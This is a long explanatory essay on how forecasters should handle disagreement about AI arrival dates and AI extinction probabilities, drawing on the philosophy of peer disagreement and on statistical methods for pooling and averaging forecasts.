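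The physicists' test checks whether disagreement exceeds the error bars, so it can't be used on probabilities of extinction, which have none. The noise model is more relevant, because random mistakes can make probabilities both more scattered and too extreme. Satopää and colleagues mention that one source of noise is the difficulty of turning a vague hunch into a number, and this is very hard to do for chances like one in a million. So noise probably explains some of the enormous range in extinction estimates, and it probably makes some of the people with the highest and lowest estimates overconfident. But the model can be used to separate noise from knowledge only when many questions have been resolved, and so far none about extinction have been.

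## Should disagreement make an individual forecaster less sure?

Evidence that many forecasters are overconfident doesn't show that any particular one is. A forecaster can accept that AI experts' intervals are too narrow and still think that the problem lies with the other experts.

For dates, that answer needs some support. In the hypothetical panel whose median dates ran from 2029 to 2050, at most 60% of the members' 80% intervals could contain the true date. A member can't consistently give her own interval more than a 60% chance of being right unless she has a reason to trust it more than her colleagues'.

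Nobody can make such a count for probabilities of extinction. Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, close to the XPT superforecasters' median, and an AI researcher puts it at 20%. Both have read the same arguments, and each knows the other's number. Aumann's theorem doesn't settle what they should do, because each suspects the other of reasoning badly. Philosophers disagree about the answer.

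### Splitting the restaurant bill

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* gives a standard example. Two friends add a tip to a restaurant bill and work out their equal shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this often, and when they disagreed in the past, a calculator showed each of them to be right about equally often. Neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should become much less confident in that answer, and shouldn't be significantly more confident in $43 than in $45. His opponents usually agree about this case.

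Christensen explains the case with a principle he calls Independence. When you decide how much weight to give someone who disagrees with you, you may consider their record, their training or how much wine they've had, but not the reasoning that led to your own answer. Otherwise you could argue that the answer is $43, so your friend is wrong, so her answer gives you no reason for doubt. A non-expert could dismiss a whole profession that way. (The exact wording is still in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's version and defends a revised one.)

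*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends a similar position, the "equal weight view", by showing what happens without it. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You have no reason to think either of you is the better judge, and you never learn the results. If you could be 70% sure of being right whenever you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you should conclude that you had been right in about 70 of them and were the better judge, even though you had only compared your answers with hers.

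Elga counts a friend as your peer on a question if, before you disagreed, you would have thought the two of you equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement. He thinks you should stick to that earlier judgement, adjusted for the circumstances. If your friend says your share of a modest dinner is $280, you can keep your answer of $28, because you would have expected the person whose answer looked insane to you to be the one who had made a mistake. That reasoning no longer works if she finds your answer just as insane and has turned out to be right in half of such disputes.

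By these standards, the researcher can't dismiss the superforecaster on the grounds that anyone at 0.4% has failed to grasp the case for danger. Nor can the superforecaster assume that anyone at 20% has been taken in by it. Each may find the other's number absurd, so neither gets the benefit of the $280 excuse. If they are peers and meet halfway, they will both say 10.2%, which is about half the researcher's original estimate and 25 times the superforecaster's. (Elga's view doesn't always require averaging, and other ways of combining the numbers give different results.)

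The superforecaster should raise their estimate substantially even if they don't regard the researcher as a peer. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's estimate is right. The superforecaster should then go from 0.4% to about 2.4%, six times as high, while the researcher should only go from 20% to 18%.

### Can someone who reasoned well hold firm?

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence people started with. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a hypothesis, and one ends up 80% sure and the other 20% sure. If both move to 50%, the one who read the evidence correctly moves as far as the one who misread it, which Kelly finds implausible. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but one person ends up 70% sure and the other 90% sure, and they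 then settle on 80% together. Kelly argues that the equal weight view now makes 80% reasonable for them, even though both misread the evidence.

Christensen replies that responding properly to disagreement is only one part of reasoning well. The pair at 80% may have handled their disagreement correctly, but their belief is still unreasonable because they misjudged the evidence before they met.

On Kelly's "total evidence view", even people who reasoned well should consider other people's reactions along with the original evidence. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to colleagues one at a time. Each of them independently rejects it. The proof is sound, but the mathematician should still become less confident, because people can't always tell whether their own reasoning is good. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions matter more, until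 the original evidence hardly matters.

Kelly's view allows whoever read the evidence about AI correctly to revise their estimate less, whether that is the superforecaster, if the evidence supports something near 0.4%, or the researcher, if it supports 20%. This is little practical help to them, since both believe they read the evidence correctly. But hundreds of people have now made forecasts about AI risk, so even on Kelly's view their opinions should count for a lot, provided they formed them separately.

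Kelly also suspects that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one probability, in which case neither person would have to change their estimate. But in his example, one person is at 70% and the other is slightly lower. It is much harder to believe that the same evidence makes both 0.4% and 20% reasonable.

Part of this dispute is about whether you should treat your own judgement the way you treat other people's. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, you have no reason to favour one just because it is yours. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should think of themselves as instruments with a certain reliability. If so, it seems you can't trust your own convictions over someone else's without some prior reason to think you're more reliable. White uses probability theory to suggest that this predicament may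 be less bad than it looks. *Not just a truthometer* rejects the comparison and argues that people can't and shouldn't treat themselves as mere devices with a certain chance of being right.

Sometimes you clearly should allow for the possibility that your own judgement is faulty. Christensen describes a volunteer in a drug trial who has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. The volunteer should be less sure of a solution to an algebra problem, however obvious it seems, even though a bystander who solves the same problem can ignore the pill. Forecasters of extinction are in a similar but milder position, because nobody has been able to check their judgement on a question like this one.

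### Who counts as an equal?

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up nearly all their controversial opinions, since there are always intelligent people who disagree. Elga answers that opponents in deep disputes rarely count as peers by his definition. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she would expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann sets those questions aside, she no longer has any definite opinion of how good Beth's judgement is, so the equal weight view gives her no definite advice.

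The dispute about AI risk is partly like this. The superforecaster and the researcher may disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, what goals it will have, and how far to trust an argument about something that has never happened. They may also disagree about what makes someone a good judge, with one pointing to a forecasting record and the other to knowledge of the technology. If they set all of this aside, they have little basis for comparing each other's judgment.

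But Elga thinks this exception applies only to the deepest disputes. People with more common ground often have to give each other's opinions significant weight. The sceptics and worried experts of 2023 had quite a lot in common, including similar forecasts of AI's abilities in 2100.

Forecasters can also check each other's judgement on questions outside the dispute, as Independence requires. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the XPT's resolved questions. This is weak evidence of how well anyone judges extinction risk, but given this result, either group would find it hard to dismiss the other as generally bad at forecasting. Most forecasters in this dispute should therefore give the other side's estimate some weight, though not necessarily equal weight.

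### Is the whole field unreliable?

A forecaster could instead conclude that nobody's opinion about extinction is very reliable. Fumerton (2010) considers a similar argument about philosophers in *You Can't Trust a Philosopher*. If most philosophers are unreliable on the questions they argue about, a philosopher can discount an opponent's disagreement. But a philosopher who argues this way also has reason to doubt their own reliability.

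Brennan (2010), in *Scepticism about Philosophy*, makes a broader argument from disagreement. Suppose there are ten competing theories of the mind, one of which is true, and equally able and well-informed philosophers are split evenly among them. A newcomer who studies the subject will end up accepting one of the theories, with about a one-in-ten chance of being right. Someone who wants to avoid error as much as to find the truth should therefore stay agnostic.

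Brennan compares philosophers to thousands of travellers who want to go to São Paulo but board flights out of Dallas at random, and a few hundred get there. The travellers can at least tell whether they have arrived, but philosophers who have found the truth look no different from those who haven't.

Brennan's argument is about newcomers. He is willing to grant that philosophers who already have opinions may be justified in keeping them, but says this wouldn't satisfy a newcomer who wants true beliefs, not just justified ones. He also assumes that studying philosophy leads people to theories at random or in proportion to their popularity, though he admits that real people have leanings.

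Some critics say the argument undermines itself, since it is itself philosophy. Brennan answers that philosophy might be reliable on just the few questions his argument needs. Seipel, in *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, replies that people can reach agreement through argument only if they already share enough assumptions. A geologist can't convince someone of continental drift if that person has no true beliefs about rocks or fossils, but this doesn't make geology unreliable. Seipel grants that newcomers may still have reason to avoid questions on which philosophers start from very different assumptions.

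People who study AI risk are in a position similar to that of Brennan's philosophers. Capable people consider the same arguments for months, still disagree, and get no feedback on who is right. A newcomer might put the risk at 0.4% or 20%, depending on whom they happened to read first. Seipel's reply also applies, because much of the disagreement in the 2023 project seemed to come from different starting beliefs.

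The parallel is close for dates. If ten forecasters give ten intervals that don't overlap, at least nine of the intervals will miss, just as at least nine of the ten theories are false.

The parallel does not hold for probabilities. Suppose ten forecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Neither extinction nor survival would prove nine of them wrong. Even if the evidence supports only one of these numbers, the others are off by at most nine percentage points. Brennan's newcomer wants a better than even chance of a true belief, but hardly any forecaster can expect to give exactly the right probability, and can only hope to give a number closer to it than the alternatives.

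Brennan's newcomer can also decline to choose a theory. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction can't avoid the question so easily, because any choice implies an estimate of the risk. It is also unclear what probability an agnostic should use, since 50% would be an alarming forecast.

### Is a low probability the default?

Sceptics may say that an agnostic should use a low number like theirs, because the researcher boldly claims a one-in-five chance of an unprecedented disaster this century, while the superforecaster merely hasn't accepted that claim. On this view, the disagreement should make the researcher less sure, but not necessarily the superforecaster.

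This is partly true. People can imagine any number of disasters, and most of them must be unlikely. But assigning some low probabilities takes much more confidence than assigning others.

The sceptics of 2023 gave a 90% chance that AI will surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. Suppose extinction would then require three more things: AI develops dangerous goals, people fail to stop it, and it manages to kill everyone. The superforecaster can arrive at 0.4% without being especially confident about any of these, by giving each about a 16% chance if the earlier ones have happened.

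The most sceptical participant in that project gave a final estimate of 0.0001%. To reach that figure by the same route, a person has to give each step only about a 1% chance, which means being about 99% sure that it won't happen. That is a strong claim about systems that nobody has built yet. A sceptic could get the same result from six steps with a 10% chance each, but would then have to show that there are six such obstacles.

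Humanity's record of survival doesn't justify an estimate of 0.0001% on its own either. Humans have survived for at least 2,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a one in 2,002 chance of extinction in the next century, or about 0.05%. That is 500 times as high as 0.0001%, and none of those past centuries had very powerful AI.

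### When two opinions point the same way

The choice of default also affects what two people should learn from each other. People who adjust their estimates after hearing each other's usually expect to end up somewhere in between. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) argue that the adjusted estimates should sometimes fall outside that range.

In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at the same dose with 96% confidence. Averaging the two confidence levels would make the doctor slightly less sure, but the doctor should become more sure because the colleague has confirmed the answer.

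Easwaran and colleagues propose that you multiply your odds by the other person's. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The doctors' odds are about 32 and 24, which multiply to about 776, or a probability of 99.9%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, this effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own.

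The rule assumes that the two people have independent evidence and would have said 50% without it. If they would both have started from some other default, the rule becomes:

new odds = your odds × the other person's odds ÷ default odds

The table applies this to the superforecaster's 0.4% and the researcher's 20%.

| Default probability of extinction | Probability after combining 0.4% and 20% |
|---|---|
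| 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.4% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

If the default is 50%, both people have found evidence against extinction, so their combined estimate should be lower than either person's own. With a default of 0.1%, both have found evidence for extinction, and their combined estimate should be higher than either person's own.

This creates a problem for the superforecaster who defends 0.4% as merely the default, because that superforecaster has no evidence either way, while the researcher has found evidence that raises the probability to 20%. A superforecaster who trusts the researcher should move to 20%. The default may be a sensible starting point, but to keep a low estimate, the superforecaster has to argue that the case for danger is weak or that the researcher is unreliable.

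Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a rough shortcut. The table probably exaggerates how much these two forecasters can learn from each other, because both have read many of the same arguments and their evidence is therefore far from independent.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Elga accepts that if 99 peers have assessed a question independently, their opinions should far outweigh yours. But people often share evidence. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, three friends in Southern California know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, and each gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday. If they multiplied their odds without allowing for this shared knowledge, they would become 98% sure, although none of them knows anything the others don't. With the default set at 80%, the rule for multiplying odds correctly leaves them at 80%.

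People make the same mistake when they count someone who has deferred to another person as a separate source. Suppose three of the researcher's colleagues haven't studied extinction and say 20% only because the researcher does. A superforecaster who averages all five numbers, including their own, gets 16%, instead of the 10% they would get by averaging with the researcher alone. The error is much larger under the multiplication rule. A newcomer who starts at a default of 1% and trusts the researcher should move to 20%. If the newcomer then counts just one of the deferring colleagues as independent, they end up at 86%.

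Low estimates can spread this way too. If ten superforecasters say 0.4% because a respected teammate did, their forecasts should count as one opinion. XPT participants discussed their forecasts in teams, and many people who worry about AI have learned from the same few writers. The number of people on each side is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence that side has.

Forecasters who move towards their peers can hide their disagreement from others. If a superforecaster and a researcher who disagree both move to 10% and publish only that, a newcomer will see two experts who agree, and can't use their original disagreement to test whether they were overconfident. It would help if forecasters published both the estimate they reached on their own and the one they reached after considering other people's views. Others could then combine the independent estimates without counting the same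 opinion twice.

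## How should the spread change one's own probability or interval?

A forecaster who gives other people's views some weight still has to work out how much to change their own forecast. Disagreement about a date can shift the forecast and widen its interval, but disagreement about the probability of extinction can only raise or lower the forecast, because it is a single number.

### Mixing everyone's dates

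The usual way to combine forecasts of a date is to mix their probability distributions. For the hypothetical panel of five forecasters whose median dates ran from 2029 to 2050, one could pick a forecaster at random, then pick a year at random from that person's distribution. The distribution of years picked this way is the equal-weight mixture, also called the linear pool.

The mixture's variance is the variance within each forecaster's distribution plus the variance between forecasters. For this panel, that gives the standard deviation of 8.7 years calculated earlier, up from 4 years for each member. The mixture's 80% interval runs from about 2027 to 2050, which is 23 years, compared with 10 years for each member.

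A physicist would be more likely to multiply the stated errors by the Birge ratio, which measures how much more the estimates disagree than those errors would predict. The ratio for this panel is about 2.2, so a standard deviation of 4 years becomes 8.6 years. The table shows that the two methods agree here only by coincidence.

| Standard deviation each forecaster states | After mixing | After scaling by the Birge ratio |
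|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.8 years | 8.6 years |
| 4 years | 8.7 years | 8.6 years |
| 10 years | 12.6 years | 10 years (the ratio is below 1, so nothing changes) |

Mixing is exactly right if one of the five has the correct distribution and nobody knows which. It keeps each person's stated uncertainty and adds the disagreement to it. Scaling assumes that all five understated their errors by the same factor. If they all state the same uncertainty, scaling replaces that figure with the spread between their estimates.

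Mixing suits a panel with rival theories, and scaling suits a panel whose members all tend to be overconfident. Scaling may still widen the intervals too little, because it doesn't account for errors the whole panel shares.

As a shortcut, some people average everyone's 10% dates, then everyone's 90% dates. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that this gives a narrower distribution than mixing. For the panel of five, it gives 2032 to 2043, which is no wider than anyone's own interval and leaves out three of the five median dates. The interval would not widen even if the forecasters were further apart.

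### Keeping your own date

By the error identity, the panel's average date is more accurate than a typical member's, so people who adopt the average don't need as wide an interval as people who keep their own date.

If the mixture describes the true date well, someone who adopts the panel's mean, 2037, will typically be off by 8.7 years, compared with 12.1 years for someone who insists on 2029 and 15.3 years for someone who insists on 2050.

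Hardly anyone who fully believed the mixture would insist on 2029. People keep an early date because they trust their own view more than the others', and they can give it more weight in the mixture to reflect that. If the 2029 forecaster gives their own distribution a weight of 60% and each of the others 10%, their median moves only to 2031, but their 80% interval widens from 2024–2034 to about 2025–2046.

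Nearly all of the extra width is on the late side, because everyone else on the panel expects a later date. Stretching the interval equally in both directions would add probability to early years that nobody on the panel thinks likely.

### When mixing makes intervals too wide

Mixing forecasters' distributions helps when the forecasters are overconfident but does harm when they are calibrated. In 2004 Stephen Hora proved that a mixture of two different calibrated distributions is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, showed that such a mixture is too wide.

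Their proof uses the percentile at which the true date fell in each person's distribution. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The percentile in the mixture is the average of the individual percentiles. Because those don't always agree, their average stays closer to the middle, so the true date lands near the middle of the mixture too often. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) gives the same warning for forecasts of when a weather event will happen, which have the same form as forecasts of when AI will arrive.

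In Krüger's example, three calibrated forecasters each state a variance of 3.5 on average. The squared error of their mean forecast averages 2.83, but the mixture of their forecasts has an average variance of 4.17.

The mixture adds the disagreement when it should subtract it. The earlier equation for a realistic panel, whose errors match its stated uncertainty, rearranges to:

squared error of the panel's mean = within-forecaster variance − between-forecaster variance

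In Krüger's example, that is 3.5 − 0.67 = 2.83. Calibrated people disagree because they know different things, and their average draws on what all of them know. Someone who adopts the mean of a calibrated panel should therefore state less uncertainty than the panel's members do.

So whether to widen or narrow one's interval depends on whether the members' stated uncertainty can be trusted, and the equation offers a quick check. For the hypothetical panel, it gives a squared error of 16 − 59.4, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. On one question that could be bad luck, but the LEAP experts' disagreement also slightly exceeds their stated uncertainty, and that result covers many questions.

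Disagreement among the LEAP experts is therefore a reason to widen one's interval. The earlier estimate of about 44% wider intervals applies to experts who keep their own dates. On the same assumptions, an expert who moves to the panel's average needs an interval only about 2% wider. Mixing would make even that expert's interval 43% wider, which leaves more room for shared errors.

The economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 pass the check. The economists typically state an uncertainty of 1.4 percentage points. If their forecasts are realistic, someone who adopts their average could state slightly less, 1.3 points, whereas mixing the forecasts gives 1.5. Professional forecasters have been overconfident at long range, so 1.5 is probably safer.

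*Forecast combinations* (2022) reports Hora's finding that mixing forecasters' probability distributions can improve calibration when the individual forecasters are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why mixing has worked so well in practice. AI experts' intervals seem too narrow, so mixing their distributions is a sensible default for forecasting dates.

### Sharpening a pooled probability

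Averaging calibrated probabilities causes the same problem. The average stays too close to what everyone would have said without any evidence.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss. The average of their forecasts is also two-thirds, which is right if they saw the same toss. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is three-quarters.

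Some methods "extremize" the average forecast, which means pushing it towards 0% or 100%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in its model of forecasters with different information, a small push is more likely to improve the average forecast than to harm it.

For rare events, it is easy to adjust the average forecast in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The pooled forecast should be higher than 30%, because the forecasters have evidently seen signs of rain. A crude method that pushes forecasts away from 50% would instead move it towards zero. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) deals with this problem by building the base rate into the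 pooled forecast.

Sharpening a pooled estimate means moving it further from the base rate, but nobody knows the base rate for extinction by AI. A forecaster sharpening a pooled estimate of 2% would raise it if they think the base rate is 0.1%, and lower it if they think the base rate is 10%.

Overconfidence can also remove the need to sharpen an average forecast, meaning to move it further from even odds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider two forecasters who start from even odds and have separate evidence. Each forecaster's evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1, but each reports 16 to 1. Multiplying the justified odds gives the correct combined odds of 16 to 1, which is also the average of the two reports.

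The case for sharpening estimates of AI risk is weak. Most forecasters have read the same arguments, and some of them are probably overconfident.

### Two ways to average extinction estimates

Suppose someone wants to combine the sceptics' 0.12% with the worried experts' 20%. The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, is 10.1%.

The main alternative to the arithmetic mean is the geometric mean of the odds. The two probabilities correspond to odds of 0.0012 and 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.017, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%, about a sixth of the arithmetic mean.

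| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% (XPT superforecasters and AI experts) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.12% and 20% (sceptics and worried experts) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| One in 100 billion and 20% | 10% | 0.00016% |
| 0% and 20% | 10% | 0% |

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean hardly matters for the XPT medians, but it makes a large difference when one estimate is tiny. If the lower of two estimates drops from 0.12% to one in 100 billion, the arithmetic mean barely changes, while the geometric mean falls by a factor of about 10,000. A single estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other estimates.

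The arithmetic mean is right if one of the estimates is correct and you don't know which. Tammet and colleagues imagine a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%.

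The geometric mean can mislead when experts' estimates are extremely far apart. For example, one expert gives a wild mushroom a 50% chance of being deadly, and another gives it one in a trillion. The geometric mean is about one in a million, which makes the mushroom seem safe to eat. But if each expert is equally likely to be the one who knows mushrooms, the chance is 25%, which is far too high to risk eating it.

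The arithmetic mean can go wrong too. Suppose a doctor who hasn't seen a patient's test result gives a 10% chance of a disease, and a colleague who has seen it gives one in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.33%. If the colleague knows everything the first doctor does, the right answer is one in 10,000, so the geometric mean is closer.

The geometric mean works well when people assess the same evidence and make random errors that are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. It also works well when people have separate evidence and exaggerate it by just the right amount, as the 16-to-1 example shows.

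Taking the geometric mean of the odds also gives more consistent results when new evidence arrives. Suppose both sides learn something that doubles their odds of catastrophe. With the geometric mean, they get the same answer whether they combine their estimates before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean, estimates of 0.12% and 20% give 18.3% if they combine first and 16.8% if they update first.

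The geometric mean has been slightly more accurate than the arithmetic mean on ordinary questions. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score was about 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. But the forecasts in that test ranged only from 1% to 99%, so the test doesn't show how to treat a forecast of one in a million.

Forecasts from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, show how the choice of average can affect a pooled probability. Six members gave probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The group used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 17.3%.

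Three members also answered the question for an alien invasion, giving 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. The geometric mean of these answers is 0.00014%, but without the lowest it would be 0.003%, more than twenty times as high. The result therefore depends largely on how low one person's answer was.

A reasonable compromise for AI risk is to use one method within each camp, sceptics and worried experts, and another between them. Much of the variation among superforecasters who give tiny probabilities is probably noise, so the median summarises that group well because it ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. The gap between the camps looks more like a clash between two views of the world, of which at most one can be about right, so a suitable way to combine them is an arithmetic mean of the two medians, weighted by how likely you think each view is to be correct.

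### What decisions and research need

The choice of average can decide whether a precaution seems worthwhile. A measure that would halve the risk of extinction, but whose drawbacks are as bad as a two-percentage-point increase in that risk, would be worth adopting only if the risk is above 4%. It would therefore be worth adopting if we use the arithmetic mean of the two camps, 10.1%, but not if we use the geometric mean, 1.7%.

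If you think each camp is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the right average to use. The measure would lower the risk by 10 percentage points if the worried experts are right and by 0.06 points if the sceptics are, which averages to about 5 points. It would achieve the same reduction if everyone agreed that the risk was 10.1%.

The spread does, however, affect the value of research. Suppose a study could reveal which camp is right before anyone adopts the measure. If the worried experts were right, people would adopt it and gain 10 − 2 = 8 points. If the sceptics were right, people would drop it and gain nothing. The average gain is 4 points, compared with about 3 for adopting the measure without the study, so the study is worth about one percentage point of extinction risk. If everyone were already sure that the risk was 10.1%, the study would be worth nothing.

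That is the value of a perfect study. Real research on this disagreement would be worth much less, because the best question the 2023 participants found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

### Do averages exaggerate the risk?

In a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy, a health economist argued that most estimates of AI risk are too high because people combine uncertain probabilities badly. The economist's method came from a paper on why humans haven't found aliens. According to that paper, the average number of civilisations in our galaxy could be large even if we are quite likely to be alone.

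The essay divides an AI catastrophe into six steps, adapted from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Two of the steps are that AI is hard to align with human goals and that a misaligned AI could gain enough power to take over. In a survey for the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the typical answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, and the geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%. The essay presented 1.6% as the best estimate and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

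The results bunch near zero because the steps' probabilities are multiplied, so one low answer can shrink the total by a larger factor than one high answer can raise it. If all six steps have a 60% chance, the total is 4.7%. Lowering one step to 5% cuts the total to 0.4%, but raising that step to 100% instead increases it only to 7.8%.

Commenters pointed out that the overall risk can't be 1.6%, because in the essay's results the risk had a 7.6% chance of being above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall risk. The geometric mean describes a typical simulated world, but someone deciding whether to take precautions needs the arithmetic mean.

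Others objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives every step a 20% chance, for a total of 0.006%, and another gives every step 90%, for a total of 53%. The average of their totals is 27%. If a computer instead picks each step's estimate at random from either person, the average falls to 2.8%, because most draws combine low estimates for some steps with high estimates for others, which matches neither person's view.

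To check how much this mattered, the entrant multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead. The arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question also raised the geometric mean, to about 7%, so the headline figure depended heavily on a few very low answers.

Critics also pointed out that a model that requires six conditions to hold for catastrophe, but none for survival, tends to produce low probabilities of catastrophe.

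The essay's advice on research is sounder than its estimate. In its analysis, the low-risk and high-risk worlds differed most clearly in whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. If that is right, studying this step would tell us more about which kind of world we live in than refining the average would.

### Doing without extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose using these numbers in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a good record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have data on thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory.

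They argue that a good forecasting record can't show whether someone's very low probabilities are accurate. Imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who also knows it but never reports anything below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, you would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

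Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that governments must justify restricting people's freedom, and a guess doesn't do that. They accept companies using such forecasts privately, and governments using forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. For extinction risk, they want policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

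A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high.

Governments still have to weigh the possibilities even if they refuse to give a probability. If a government rejects the measure described earlier, which is worth adopting when the risk is above 4%, it is acting as if the risk is lower. There may be good political reasons to require every policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, such as the need for public consent, but this rule has much the same effect as assuming the risk is negligible.

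Lohn (2026) takes a milder position in the policy brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He would still ask experts for a probability, and recommends reporting Belief and Plausibility alongside it.

Two people could give very different probabilities and still agree about the evidence for catastrophe. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the weight for catastrophe by the total weight for and against it. If both assign 0.05% to the evidence for it, but one assigns 49.95% to the evidence against it and the other 0.15%, their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%. They disagree about the case for safety and how much they don't know, but comparing their probabilities wouldn't show this.

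The result of combining experts this way also depends on how their answers are interpreted and which rule is used. Lohn takes two experts, one 15% sure of catastrophe and the other 20% sure. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined range is 32% to 100%. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives a range of 3% to 32%. Lohn admits that these rules can produce strange results and that none is always best.

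The method can help people find out why they disagree, but not how much to spend. A policymaker given a range of 3% to 32% still has to decide which part of it to act on.

### How to revise a forecast

For a date:

1. Write down your median and 80% interval before looking at anyone else's. Then collect recent forecasts of the same milestone, counting people who copied one another as one forecaster.
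2. Give each forecast, including your own, a weight that reflects how likely it is to be the best one. If your own gets more than an equal share, write down why.
3. Mix the distributions and read the new median and interval from the result. Don't average the endpoints.
4. Narrow the result only if the forecasters have a good record of calibration at a similar range and usually disagree by less than their stated uncertainty.

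For a probability of extinction:

1. Write down your own number, then choose one number for each rival view. A median works well if a group includes very small answers or zeros.
2. Decide how likely each view is to be right, and take the weighted arithmetic mean. A sceptic at 0.12% who gives the worried experts a one-in-ten chance of being right should move to about 2.1%.
3. Push the result further only if you can name separate evidence behind the different estimates. Push it away from the default you started with, not automatically towards zero.
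4. Calculate the geometric mean as well. If it would change your decision, the decision depends on how seriously you take the lowest estimates, so examine the reasons for those first.
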